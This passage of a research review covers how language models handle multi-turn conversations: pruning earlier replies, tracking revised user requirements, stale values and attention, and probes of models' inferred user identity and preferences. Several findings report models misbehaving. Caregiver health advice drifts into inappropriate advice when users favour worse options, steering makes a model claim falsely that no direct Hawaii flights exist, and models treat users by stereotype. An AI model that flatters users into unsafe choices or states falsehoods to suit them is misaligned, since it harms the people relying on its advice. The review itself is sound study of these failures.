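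The effect of replacing a reply had almost no relation to how far the reply was from the end of the conversation, so a simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies would not single out the harmful ones.

### When the earlier reply is needed

In one of the real conversations, a user asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the assistant's list, nobody could know which reference the user meant. Similarly, if the software deletes "How about Pewter?" from the cat conversation, the model can't determine what "Something shorter" should be shorter than, and it may suggest Pewter again. A one-sentence summary of the deleted reply would preserve the name.

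Keeping part of each assistant reply also worked best for Wang and colleagues, who studied conflicts such as the family trip with a late-night jazz show. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect when a new request conflicts with an earlier one. By default, they kept the beginning and end of each reply and cut the middle. Removing the replies lowered the model's F1 score by 1.82 points after the first stage of training and 2.48 after the second. Keeping them in full lowered it by 0.52 and 2.64 points. The 0.52-point drop is within the variation between training runs, and the model only had to classify messages, not answer them. Still, it was better at detecting conflicts between the user's own requests when it saw part of the assistant's replies than when it saw none.

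### Finding the turn where an error entered

Replacing replies one by one can reveal which one caused a failure, but only if the correct answer is known. In an ordinary chat, the only feedback may be that the user rejected the assistant's proposal. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces a method for this situation called Loci, which records how the assistant interpreted each exchange and estimates which interpretation was wrong.

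Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." It also records "direct" and "under $300". It offers the only flight that meets all three requirements, and the user turns it down. Of the five other flights available, three conflict only with the recorded time, one conflicts only with the price limit, and one conflicts with both.

Loci considers each of these flights as the one the user might want. If each interpretation is right with probability 0.9, a flight's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for every interpretation it fits and, in a simple version, by 0.1 for every one it contradicts. The four flights with one conflict each have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the flight with two conflicts has 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. Dividing by the total of 0.333 turns the weights into probabilities, *b*(*x*). The probability that an interpretation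 is wrong is then

*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), added up over the flights *x* that interpretation *i* rules out.

This is (3 × 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.333 ≈ 76% for the time, 27% for the price, and zero for "direct". The percentages can add up to more than 100 because more than one interpretation may be wrong.

Loci leaves the record alone if the highest probability is low, asks the user to confirm the interpretation if it is in between, and deletes the interpretation if it is high. Morosini and colleagues tested this in games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B played both sides and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 for starting again and 20.2 for checking the most recent interpretations first.

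Llama was worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes. When each chose which interpretations the user should confirm or reject, Loci needed 41% fewer interactions.

The method requires a list of everything the user might want and assumes that the user's wishes do not change, so it works better for bookings than for essays. It also assumes that the user answers every check correctly.

### Selective or wholesale removal

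Deleting all the assistant's replies makes most sense when the user's messages contain everything the task requires, as they do by the end of the benchmark conversations. It makes much less sense when the user is revising something the assistant wrote, such as a program or a list of references. This may explain the losses that Li and colleagues found in code, since each new version of a program can build on the last.

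Selective removal could in principle avoid both problems, but choosing what to remove is difficult. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, for each new message, whether the assistant's earlier replies would improve the answer. Their software kept the replies if

P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (relative length of the replies) ≥ τ,

where λ sets how much weight the cost receives and τ is a threshold. This retained over 99% of the performance of always keeping the replies while using 87% of the tokens. The saving is modest, and the classifier's predictions were weak, with an F1 of 0.61. It also kept or removed all the replies together, so it could not keep a useful program while dropping a false claim.

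Users may be better placed to make that choice. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a chat interface in which users can describe changes to the earlier conversation and a language model rewrites the transcript to match. The model must regenerate the whole transcript for each edit, so each correction takes more computation as the conversation grows. For now, one-sentence summaries are a reasonable compromise, because they record what the assistant proposed but omit most of the details it might wrongly reuse.

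## Keeping track of which requirements still hold

A one-sentence summary can record that the assistant suggested "Pewter", but the model must also work out what the user decided about it. An active requirement is one that still applies, not one the user only mentioned, rejected or later replaced. Suppose the user in the cat conversation writes "Maybe a name that starts with M?" and then "No, forget that. Something shorter." The active requirements are that the name suits a grey cat and is shorter than "Pewter". But "starts with M" stays in the transcript, and the network receives it as input for every later reply.

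The older booking systems overwrote a slot when the user's goal changed. A transcript only grows, and the activations at "starts with M" are the same whether or not the user later withdraws that requirement. The model has to recognize the cancellation at later positions, each time it infers what the user wants.

*How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (2026) uses a simple rule for bookings. The user's latest requirement stays active, and an offer from the assistant changes nothing unless the user accepts it. But when a user accepts by referring back to an offer, the details may appear only in the assistant's message, so software that deletes old replies could delete an active requirement.

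Some changes affect requirements that the user doesn't mention. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an assistant that has searched for hotels and filtered them by location, then by rating. "Also check the reviews" adds a step, and "Never mind the fancy options" cancels the rating filter. "I'd rather be near the airport" replaces the location, which makes the list of well-rated hotels out of date, although the user still wants a good rating. A model that judged each step separately wrongly kept that list. When the model only classified the user's message and ordinary software worked out the consequences, the system did as well as an ideal planner with every model tested.

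The opposite mistake is to drop something that still holds. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) gives an example in which candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5. The model must choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws B's priority, but the answer is still B because it has the highest score. Several of the ten models tested were good at changing an answer when a withdrawal required it but worse at keeping one when it did not. Letting the models reason briefly before answering narrowed this gap for many of them.

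A requirement can also remain valid without applying to the current request, as when a vegetarian asks for a menu for guests who eat meat. *PairPref* (2026) tests such cases by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the situation.

### Four bags of onions or two

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models follow the requirements that still hold. They adapted 414 tasks from the benchmark of gradually revealed instructions, covering tool calls, code, database queries and mathematics. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to calculate the cost (4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300).

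In the basic version, called Original, the user states the goal, the number of bags, the weight and the price in separate messages. The other three versions insert two more user messages after the second of these. In Neutral, the user asks two questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters, without changing it. In Revised, the user proposes 2 bags and then accepts the change, so the answer becomes $150. In Retained, the user makes the same proposal and then rejects it.

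The researchers also put each task into a single message to separate the effect of the change from the effect of having multiple turns. One control states the revised task, with 2 bags from the start. Two others give the original task, then propose the change and accept or reject it. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

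| Version of the task | Correct answer | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bags (Original) | $300 | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Four bags and two clarifying questions (Neutral) | $300 | not tested | 51.00% |
| Four bags, then an accepted change to two (Revised) | $150 | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| Four bags, then a rejected change to two (Retained) | $300 | 84.21% | 47.37% |
| Two bags from the start | $150 | 90.85% | not tested |

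Spreading the task over several turns lowers accuracy by 36.30 points, by far the largest loss. A rejected proposal lowers it by another 8.06 points, but two harmless questions lower it by 4.43, so only 3.63 points are specific to the rejection. The corresponding figure for an accepted change is 1.12 points. Within a single message, a proposal and decision lowered accuracy by 5.74 points when the user accepted the change and 7.52 when the user rejected it. Models can therefore get wrong which requirements still hold even when there are no earlier turns.

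A rejected proposal lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Averaged equally across the four kinds of task, Qwen3-8B lost 18.6 points compared with Original, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 2.2.

Some results don't fit the general pattern. In the coding tasks, the proposed change was a new name for the function. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% both in Original and after an accepted change, 81% after a rejected change, and only 58% after two neutral questions about the name. Nobody proposed a change in the neutral questions, so confusion over rejected proposals can't explain that drop.

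### What the wrong answers contain

Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as in effect. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposed raising Jairus's pay to $0.90, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and calculated that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the correct difference is $6. In another problem, Greta puts half of a $2,400 paycheck into retirement savings and spends 20% of it on a car. The user changed the 20% to 21%, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20% and calculated that she has $720 left over instead of $696.

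To find out how common such errors are, the researchers took conversations that ten models had got right in Original and wrong after a proposal, and searched the final replies for the rejected proposal or the replaced requirement. The rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 new errors (59.63%), and the replaced requirement in 201 of 649 (30.97%). Both rates were higher in mathematics, at 67.70% and 47.94%, perhaps because models reused intermediate results calculated with the old number.

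These percentages probably overstate how often the inactive requirement caused the error. The search covered explanations and code comments, so a reply that correctly noted the user's rejection of 2 bags would count if it was wrong for some other reason. The paper also doesn't report how often correct replies contain the same material.

Many of the new errors may come from ordinary variation between conversations. According to the published scores, the ten models together answered 403 fewer conversations correctly in Retained than in Original. Since 748 went from right to wrong, 345 must have gone from wrong to right. A rejected proposal is unlikely to have helped in so many cases, so chance probably also changed a similar number from right to wrong.

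### More changes in one conversation

Accuracy falls further when the user keeps proposing and rejecting changes. The researchers tested four models, with 4 to 26 billion active or total parameters, on 372 tasks that each had four different proposals. Accuracy fell from 47.58% with no proposals to 32.19% after one rejection, 27.08% after two and 26.81% after four, so the first rejection caused most of the drop. Four rounds of neutral questions lowered accuracy from 47.58% to 39.45%. Four rounds of clarifying questions after the user's decision lowered it by 2.72 points if the user had rejected the proposal and by 3.50 if they had accepted it.

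In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) combined three kinds of change in the same conversation. The user could reveal a detail, revise one or switch to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. To be able to check the model's answers, they started from a task with a known answer and invented the earlier turns. If the task was to find a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask about New York and later change the location. Every conversation ended with the original task, so the known answer still applied.

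Each kind of change occurred twice, over up to seven turns. All nine models did worse on school mathematics, losing 16% to 23% of their accuracy. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On software repair, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points. Those zeros are poor evidence that the models lost track of the requirements, because agents such as GPT-5.1 reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

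In mathematics, the researchers also varied each kind of change separately with four of the models. More changes of any kind lowered accuracy, even when the user only revealed details. Outdated requirements therefore can't account for the whole loss.

### Why so many database scores are near 42%

On Chen and colleagues' database tasks, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of 107 tasks in Original, or about 42% to 43%. The five included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. All five scored above 92% when they received the same tasks in one message. Such different models would be unlikely to get such similar scores by chance, so something about the test may be limiting them.

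Counting only the final reply may contribute, but it can't be the main cause. Older models averaged only 36% on database tasks in the original benchmark, even though it accepted a correct answer in any reply.

Tack and colleagues also scored only the last reply, and their database results fell much less. GPT-5.5 dropped from 80% to 71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75% to 72%. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped the most, by 23 points. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different set of database questions. Their simulated user also introduced new details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have made them harder to overlook.

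After training on similar conversations, Gemma 4 solved 64% of the tasks, so the tasks do not limit models to 42%. The models without this training must have missed available information or failed to put it into the form of final answer the test required.

### Training on the requirements that remain

The training method relies on the fact that models do well when they receive the task in one message. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher whose weights stay fixed and a student whose weights change:

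1. The student reads the whole conversation, including any rejected or replaced requirements, and writes a final answer.
2. The teacher receives a single message containing only the active requirements. In the onion task, this says 2 bags if the user accepted the change and 4 if not.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
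4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If the answer has *n* tokens, and *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at token *t*, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = (1/*n*) Σₜ JS(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. After training, the student works from the conversation alone, without the teacher.

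Across four models, the method raised average accuracy from 40.31% to 51.12%. Training the student only to imitate the teacher's correct answers raised it to 47.39%. The gains were largest for tool calls, at 21.46 points.

Most of this improvement came from handling gradually revealed tasks better, and the models did not become less sensitive to proposals. Accuracy rose from 46.10% to 59.42% in Original but only from 31.46% to 38.57% after a rejected change, so the gap between the two widened from 14.6 to 20.9 points. The gap between Original and accepted changes widened from 5.1 to 8.5 points. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy after rejected changes fell from 37.86% to 23.30%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rejected changes remain difficult.

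### Changes that the user only implies

Users often make a requirement obsolete without saying so. *STALE* (2026) gives the example of a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The user never says "I moved out of Seattle", but an assistant that still recommends a Seattle dentist has probably missed the move. Similarly, a user who cycles to work and then reports an injury may need another way to commute for a while.

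The new lease implies a change of address and is good evidence that the old one no longer holds, so an assistant should usually update the address. The late-night jazz show conflicts with the family trip but leaves open whether the children are still coming, so the assistant should usually ask.

Both cases require the model to notice that two statements conflict. Wang and colleagues found that when models missed a conflict, they usually classified the new request as a normal continuation of the conversation. Asking models directly about conflicts did not always help. GPT-5.5 pointed out 30% of the conflicts in its ordinary replies but identified only 11.67% when it had to label each message as a normal continuation, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict.

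Measuring this over months is hard because researchers seldom know when a real person's preference changed, or why. HorizonBench, which Li (2026) developed with eleven co-authors, avoids the problem by simulating the users. A program keeps a structured record of each user's preferences and life events, and generates conversations from it over a six-month timeline. The record shows which event changed which preference, so researchers can trace a wrong answer to the change that the model missed. The benchmark has 4,245 test items from 360 simulated users. (Expired preferences can also return through memory stores, as *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found.)

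### Length, position and conflicting values

A model may follow an early instruction less reliably because the conversation has become long, because the instruction is far from the current question, or because later text conflicts with it. Long conversations usually involve all three, so a decline over many turns isn't enough to tell which one is responsible.

Earlier research mostly examined one of these at a time. In 2024, researchers placed a fact at different positions in a long text and measured whether models could find it. In 2025, Zhao, Hong and colleagues introduced PrefEval to test whether models still follow a preference that the user stated or implied earlier in a long conversation. It has 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 topics. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that models become worse at recalling a value after repeated updates to it.

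In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the three factors. They first gave models a list that repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, with unrelated lines as padding. They then replaced updates with padding to remove the conflict without changing the length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without updates, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value of the right variable.

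Larger models handled more updates before failing. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters made errors after 64 updates, but they answered every question correctly on a list of the same length (320 lines) with no updates. With 256 updates, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

The position of a message can also affect whether a model uses outdated information. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user mentions an old preference and clearly says it no longer applies. Moving this message closer to the question, without changing any words, raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave an old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave an old preference in either arrangement.

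The strongest models still fail when the updates depend on one another. In one test, models read a log of 2,048 operations that moved items such as parcels between 16 slots, then had to say what a slot currently held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although 9 of Opus's failures were replies that reached the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given only the final contents of the slots. Few chats resemble such a log. In a simpler test of decisions with changing constraints, four reasoning models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

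These experiments show that length alone does little harm when the model only has to look up a value, but it may matter more in other tasks. The rounds of neutral questions about the onions added no conflicting requirement, yet they lowered accuracy by about 8 points. They also added several of the model's own replies, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

Advice can deteriorate in a similar way. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tracked the health advice that models gave to caregivers. All but one model gave appropriate advice in 88.0% to 96.4% of first replies. Of the cases that started well, between 59.2% and 96.1% stayed appropriate through the fifth turn, depending on the model, even though the follow-up messages were neutral. The decline was much steeper when the caregiver favoured a worse option. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 5 had switched to inappropriate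 advice 7.1% of the time by its first reply, 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth turn.

### How an old value wins

A model may answer with an old value even though its activations still encode the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe to read the current value from the activations just before the answer. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% with randomly reassigned labels.

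The researchers traced the wrong choice to attention. In Qwen, the old values' share of the attention that went to old and current values together was 19.4 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers. A simplified model with one layer shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of copying a value equals the attention it receives. Then

P(current) / P(any old value) = exp(*s*_c / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*),

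where *s*_c is the attention score of the current value, *s*ⱼ is the score of the old value *j*, and *T* controls how strongly attention favours high scores. If the current value receives three times as much attention as each old one, the model chooses it with probability 3/4 when there is one old value, 3/6 when there are three and 3/12 when there are nine. Each old value is weaker than the current one, but together they can win.

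To test this explanation, the researchers raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected parts of the network. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 41.71% to 88.63%, and no previously correct answer became wrong. This is good evidence that attention contributes to the errors, but it is not yet a practical fix for ordinary chats. The software must first identify the current value, which it could do here only because the conversations followed fixed patterns.

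A developer who knows the current value can also write it before the question. This reminder raised Llama's accuracy only to 65.38%, but for Qwen and Mistral models it worked better than changing their attention. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 40.52% to 98.54%, compared with 41.67% for adjusting the model's attention by a fixed amount.

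## How a model represents the user, and how that changes

A reply depends on both which requirements still hold and who the user seems to be. If the message asking for a cat name begins with "I'm eight", the assistant will probably use simpler words and may suggest different names. A user model is the language model's internal representation of who the user is and what they know or prefer.

A model can draw on three kinds of evidence about the user. Users state some facts, such as their age. Their wording suggests other traits, so "pls name my kitty" makes a young user more likely. Their choices show preferences, so someone who turns down "Pewter" and "Marmalade" but accepts "Ash" probably likes short names. For a stated fact, the model only has to find the right words in the transcript. A trait inferred from wording is a guess that the next message may contradict, and a preference often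 becomes clear only after several choices over several turns.

As with the task state, the network infers all this again from the context for each reply. Ten messages after "I'm eight", there is much more text that may point elsewhere. Two replies to the same person can therefore rest on different inferences, even though nothing about the person has changed. (A stored profile of the user works like a stated fact, because it usually reaches the network as text.)

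### Probes for age, gender, education and income

The usual way to look for a user model comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues' *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with the users' traits, so they used language models to role-play 13,900 conversations with users of a given age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

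After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same with another trait, and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. Each probe multiplies the activations *x* by learned weights θ and turns the result into a probability,

P(user belongs to the group) = σ(*x* · θ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers call these reading probes. They also trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer.

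To test whether these activations affect the reply, they steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in layers 20 to 29. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, one steered toward each of two contrasting groups, and asked GPT-4 to match the replies to the groups, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

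| Trait | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Steering could change the factual claims in a reply as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it toward treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

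### A classifier that only counts words

The high accuracies look like strong evidence of a user model, but a probe can also succeed because the answer is obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed comparing every probe with a floor, the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the text alone. The relevant quantity is then

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

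where the ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the full input. For example, if the floor is 70% and the ceiling 100%, a probe with 97% accuracy recovers nine tenths of the gap. If the floor is 96%, the same probe recovers only a quarter of a very small gap, which may be no more than chance.

Garg's baseline for the conversations of Chen and colleagues was a classifier that used only short sequences of words or characters, and its accuracy was 92% to 98%. The published accuracies of the reading probes were all within the classifier's margin of error, and those of the control probes were slightly lower than the classifier's accuracy.

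The role-played conversations are a problem because a language model told to write as an older adult will mention grandchildren and retirement, and a classifier can get the label right from those words without representing the user. Some of the cues may also have been habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Testing the probes on another model's conversations would be fairer too, because a probe that still did well would have found something less dependent on the exact wording.

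Garg concludes that the probe accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model. The critique doesn't apply to the steering experiments, because it concerns only what a probe can detect. In those experiments, the question stayed the same and only the activations differed between the two replies, so word counts can't explain why the replies differed in the expected direction.

An ordinary conversation may never move the activations as far as steering does, a weakness the steering results share with the injected concept vectors described earlier. Steering may also make the model bring up money or old age without changing how it represents the user.

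*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a compact representation of the user that researchers can read from a model's activations, alter and write back. Altering the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. This matters more than a change of tone because it determines whether the user gets help.

### Stated identity and stereotypes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates. They avoided role-played users because such users' traits come through mostly as stereotypes. The simulated user either stated an age group, gender, race or socioeconomic status in the introduction or gave no such information. Six rounds of small talk about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits followed. The topics were neutral in some conversations and stereotypical of a particular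 group in others.

They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B in two ways. They trained probes on the introductions alone and applied them later in the conversation. They also added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and checked which group had the lowest surprisal, −log P(group), and was therefore the most likely continuation.

When the topics were neutral, stated facts mostly remained decodable to the end of the conversation. The user's socioeconomic status still had the lowest surprisal in at least 99% of conversations for every model, and the user's age group did in about 90%. The figure for gender was the lowest, falling to 69% in Gemma. Probe accuracy varied more between models, staying above 90% for every trait in Llama but falling to 67% for age in OLMo.

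The introduction was still in the model's context despite these declines. The inference at the end of the conversation reflected it less, or the probe no longer measured the same thing there. The second explanation is plausible because the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child" as the conversation went on, even when the user had given no age and the topics were neutral. The truth probes described earlier may have changed their meaning in a similar way.

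A model may also represent a fact without using it. By the end of the conversation, Gemma named the right age group in about 38% of its answers to questions where the user's age mattered. It named a single wrong group in 0.4%, and about 56% mentioned no age group.

Stereotypical topics had a large effect when users had stated nothing about their identity. In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. This is better evidence that the models represent the user's identity than high accuracy on role-played chats. The probes were trained on introductions that named the group, so a word-counting classifier trained on the same sentences would not have learned to connect miso soup with being Asian. However, the probes may be detecting only that the topic is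 associated with a group, not that the model has drawn a conclusion about the user.

The models' answers suggest that they sometimes apply the association to the user. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. But when users asked directly what their race or gender was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so asking a model what it has inferred about a user is a poor way to find out.

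Stereotypes sometimes outweighed the gender a user had stated. For example, when a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about hobbies associated with women, Gemma's later answers were more likely to treat him as a woman. Across all combinations of stated and stereotyped gender, the share of such answers rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Llama was less affected, but its probes still indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

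Steering the activations back toward the stated group gave that group the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. For users who had stated nothing, steering toward "no information" did not remove the stereotypes and made some answers more stereotypical.

### Tone without an inferred identity

Small differences in phrasing can also change the reply. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One contained features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests still asked for the same thing as the original.

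Across four models, the softer requests tended to produce plainer and less formal documents, most clearly in emails and job applications. The complexity of a request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, so simple imitation does not fully explain this.

The researchers suggest that the models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. Their own test with names makes this doubtful. When they added an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had no effect on the reply, although a probe could read its gender from the activations with 72% accuracy. If the models adapted their writing to the user's gender, a name should have had some influence. More likely, they respond to the tone directly. (A probe could tell the two versions apart with 99% accuracy, but GPT-4 had written them to differ in just these words, so Garg's objection applies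 here too.)

Whether the model inferred a gender matters little to the person who receives a plainer job application, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because removing names and pronouns from requests would not remove the effect.

### Preferences found by asking

Preferences are harder to study than age or gender because they depend on the task, and users rarely list them. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated user up to three hidden preferences and let the assistant ask up to ten questions. The assistant succeeded if its recommendation or summary satisfied every preference. Success rates across the benchmark, which also included Twenty Questions, ranged from 32% to 98%.

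With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The order of the questions also mattered. In one case, a user visiting Mumbai avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked general questions and found this preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions, regional dishes and festivals, and found it only with its fifth.

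However, the assistant failed to find a preference less often than it found one and later neglected it, contradicted it, or applied it only in part. Models fail in a similar way with active requirements.

Success rose sharply when the simulated user could also comment on each draft summary. For summaries of patents, GPT-4o-mini went from 64% to 100%. Tsaknakis and colleagues expected this, because a user who comments on drafts reveals their preferences directly. The comments also let the assistant fix a draft that had failed to use information already in the conversation.

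### Preferences revealed by choices

A user who only chooses between options never states a preference, so the model has to combine evidence from several rounds. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user then says which flight is best.

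Bayes' rule, which the older booking systems used to update their beliefs, gives the best possible inference here. Suppose for simplicity that every user cares only about price, only about duration or only about stops, with equal probability. One of the paper's examples begins with these flights:

- 10 hours 15 minutes, two stops, $100
- 4 hours 24 minutes, no stops, $750
- 7 hours 13 minutes, one stop, $370

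The user picks the nonstop flight. That rules out price and leaves duration and stops with a probability of 1/2 each. The next round offers these:

- 5 hours 20 minutes, one stop, $290
- 10 hours 45 minutes, two stops, $150
- 5 hours 5 minutes, one stop, $370

This time the user picks the last flight. Someone who cares about duration would always choose it, while someone who cares about stops would be indifferent between the two one-stop flights and choose it half the time. The weights are therefore 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for duration and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for stops, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%.

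In the real experiment, users could care about all four features to different degrees, which gave 624 possible combinations of preferences. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. The table compares several language models with people who played the assistant and with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
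|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayes' rule | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's answers | 57% | 76% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor running 30 rounds instead of five helped much. The models are all older, and the paper doesn't establish how models trained to reason would do.

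Part of the difficulty was again using what the models had inferred. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a program choose a flight from those ratings. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the models to choose a flight themselves.

Training Gemma to imitate the Bayesian program worked better than training it on the correct answers, even though the program often guessed wrong in early rounds. The program's guesses reflect the evidence so far, while the correct answers depend on preferences the assistant cannot yet know. The skill also carried over to a task with real products, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%.

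With human users, the untrained models did well from the first round but still did not improve. People's preferences are fairly predictable, and *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) mentions the shortcut of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant can therefore seem to know a user when it is only assuming typical preferences, and it serves people with unusual preferences worst.

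*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines three versions of Gemma. The untrained version agreed with the Bayesian program about as often as chance, and probes found no sign of the right beliefs about the user's preferences. The version trained on the program's answers agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers, and its middle layers encoded the beliefs most clearly.

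This comparison largely answers Garg's objection. All three versions received the same text, so probes that merely read the answer from the words should have succeeded with the untrained version too. Tsvilodub and colleagues also transferred the beliefs from the Bayesian version to the one trained on correct answers, which raised that version's agreement with the program, though not to the Bayesian version's level. A language model can thus have a user model that it updates from the user's choices and uses to make recommendations, but this one acquired it through special training.

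*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models to write down their estimate of a user's taste in films, score every candidate film against it and recommend the one that scores highest. Anyone who reads the estimate can see why the model chose that film, and can correct the estimate if it is wrong.

### An expert addressed as a beginner

An assistant's replies can become more or less technical even when the user's knowledge stays the same, because each reply depends on a different context and a different latest question. Suppose a chemist preparing a handout for students asks, "What is a buffer solution?" The assistant starts by explaining what an acid is. The chemist then asks how ionic strength affects the apparent pKa of phosphate, and the reply becomes technical. When the chemist next asks, "What does the p in pH stand for?", the assistant goes back to explaining acids.

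This example is invented, but several findings make it plausible. A simple question is easy to mistake for a sign of ignorance. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) includes a prompt for classifying users by expertise that describes a novice as someone who "may ask questions that are vague, general, irrelevant, or based on incorrect assumptions". By that standard, the chemist's first question looks like a novice's.

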